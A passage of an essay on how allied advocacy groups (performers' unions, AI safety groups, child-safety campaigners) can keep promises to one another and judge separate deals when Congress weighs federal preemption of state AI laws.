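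Those lawyers can also propose fixes. In 2025 the obvious fix was to put state laws on voices and likenesses in a separate exemption, outside the burden test, and to name the ELVIS Act as an example. If Cruz had agreed, r would have risen sharply and creators would have had a serious offer to consider. If he had refused, creators would have learned how he expected the clause to work.

Congressional staff often show a draft to one group on condition that the group keeps it confidential. A group that breaks this promise may not see the next draft. The allies can agree that a group bound by secrecy will at least tell the others which red line is at stake, and will ask the staff for permission to show the text to the allies' shared lawyers.

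Advance notice of a separate deal matters most when the member offered it is inclined to accept. The safety group in the example could have kept creators in the alliance by offering them something worth 2 or 3, but it needed time to make the offer. A week's notice would be useless in the last days of a session, so a better rule is that no member accepts, endorses or goes silent until it has spoken to the others and given them a day to respond. Groups can promise this more honestly than they can promise to refuse a deal, because a union's board cannot sign away its duty to consider a good contract for its members.

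The allies should publish their promises to one another. Courts are unlikely to enforce these promises, but if they are public, members, reporters and legislators can see when a group breaks one. The allies should not publish the terms each would accept in a deal. The White House could see from Blackburn's list of conditions in 2025 roughly what it would have to offer in 2026. A group can publish a commitment to "give a day's notice before supporting any preemption clause" without revealing its terms to an opponent.

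Allies are more likely to keep their promises when they expect to need one another again. Suppose creators who broke a promise would lose help worth 3 on later bills. An exemption certain to survive in court would then be worth 10 − 3 = 7 to them, less than the 8 they expect from holding out. An alliance formed for a single vote has no such penalty, so its members have less reason to rely on each other's promises.

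### When an ally may fairly accept

A coalition member who accepts a good separate deal has not necessarily betrayed its allies. The leaders of a performers' union answer to performers, whose voices companies can already clone. If they refuse a sound federal protection because an AI safety group wants audits, they ask their members to go without that protection for someone else's cause. Those members never voted for that, and they may doubt that the audits will ever pass. Gutmann and Thompson's suspicion of "perpetual hope" applies to allies as well as to legislators, since a joint bill that is always two years away is worth much less than a sound protection on offer now.

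The case for refusing a separate deal is also stronger for some offers than for others. The 2025 compromise would only have left creators' existing laws in place, on doubtful terms. Refusing it has worked out well for them so far, because California and New York have since passed more laws for performers, and a five-year moratorium could have kept states from enforcing some of them until 2030. The June 2026 offer was better. A child-safety group that had campaigned for KOSA for years could reasonably have taken a national law in exchange for some weaker state ones, particularly if it thought the bill would otherwise fail again.

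Whether that would have been fair to the group's allies depends on whose laws it gave up. If the clause displaced only state laws on children's safety, the group would have been trading its own protections, and safety advocates could have objected only to not being told in advance. If it also displaced state laws on frontier models, the group would have been trading away its partners' protections as well. The Center for American Progress reports that Blackburn feared the 2025 moratorium could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and another group's gains would not have reassured her constituents.

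A member can also accept an offer without changing sides, by taking the exemption, ending its campaign and saying publicly that it still opposes the rest of the bill. The alliance loses that member's lobbying, but it can still cite the statement to correct a senator who claims that creators are satisfied. Sponsors may refuse to grant an exemption on those terms, since they want the member to endorse the bill as much as they want it to stop campaigning.

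Safety advocates should expect the next separate deal to be offered to them. A safety group that expects catastrophe within a few years might break any promise to creators in exchange for a power to block unsafe models, like the one in September's Senate draft, even if the bill overrode Tennessee's voice law and California's rule on training data. A group that knows this about itself should tell creators at the start which offer it would accept. Creators can then press for an exemption that names those laws before the text is final, while the safety group still needs their help.
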